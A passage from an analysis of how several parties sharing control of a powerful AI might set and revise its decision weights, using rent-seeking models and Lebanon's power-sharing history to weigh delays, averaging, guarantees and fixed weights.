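Delays look more useful, and the table probably understates their benefit because it assumes that the parties know what they would do with the weight. If B can't predict whether its population will grow or shrink over the next 30 years, it has little reason to lobby for one formula over another. More generally, Milgrom and Roberts suggest that people will fight less over a rule if they adopt it long before they can tell whom it will favour, provided that changing it is slow and difficult or requires nearly everyone's agreement. Otherwise, the parties would reopen the rule as soon as they knew who was going to lose. The same condition makes mistakes hard to correct, as the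 history of the US House and the IMF suggests.

Averaging over several years works best when reviews are rare. Suppose the weights follow each party's share of computing hardware, and A rents enough chips to raise its share from 40% to 60% for one year. If a review in that year fixes the weights for the next 20 years, A gets 20 extra points for the whole period. With a ten-year average, it gets only two. But if the AI recalculates the weights every year, the average only spreads out the reward, so A gets two extra points for ten years instead of 20 for one. Averaging also delays legitimate corrections, since A would have to wait ten years for full credit even if its rise to 60% were lasting.

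Guaranteeing each party some resources regardless of its weight leaves less to compete for, just as A and B spent less on weapons when they agreed to divide half of the units equally. If a treaty guaranteed three equal parties 20% of the AI's resources each, they would waste 27% of the total on the contest instead of two thirds. A guarantee would help C most if gaining influence took so many resources that C would otherwise drop out of the contest with nothing.

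But guarantees can weaken an institution. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), Lebanon's system deliberately made the central state weak and dependent on consensus, so that in theory no community could completely dominate the others. In practice, the Maronites dominated until the civil war, because they held the presidency and it had larger powers then. A, B and C should therefore be wary of guaranteeing each party a veto or an office. A promise that the AI will never attack a party's people or take its territory would protect that party without stopping the AI from making ordinary decisions.

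Fixing the weights permanently goes further and leaves the parties nothing to compete for after they sign. The main objection, which Tullock's model supports, is that they would fight harder before signing. Permanent control of all the AI's resources is worth 2,000 units in this example, and three equal parties competing for it would together spend 1,333. Fixing the weights avoids this spending only if the parties can settle the first weights without a contest, perhaps by agreeing on equal shares before they know who will be strongest.

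The fight could also move outside the system. Schulhofer-Wohl points out that the National Pact had no procedure for adjusting the shares, so dissatisfied Lebanese leaders could accept them or threaten to overturn the arrangement. Violence was a realistic option, and in 1958 the politician Kamal Junblatt went from opposing President Camille Chamoun in parliament to armed revolt in the mountains. Parties can also fight over rules other than the weights, such as district boundaries or who counts as a citizen.

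Fixed weights suit parties that have already given up the means to fight. Parties that could still leave would probably do better with the smallest-change rule. It prevents revisions that only redistribute influence, but it would give each party a reason to exaggerate how well it would do by leaving.
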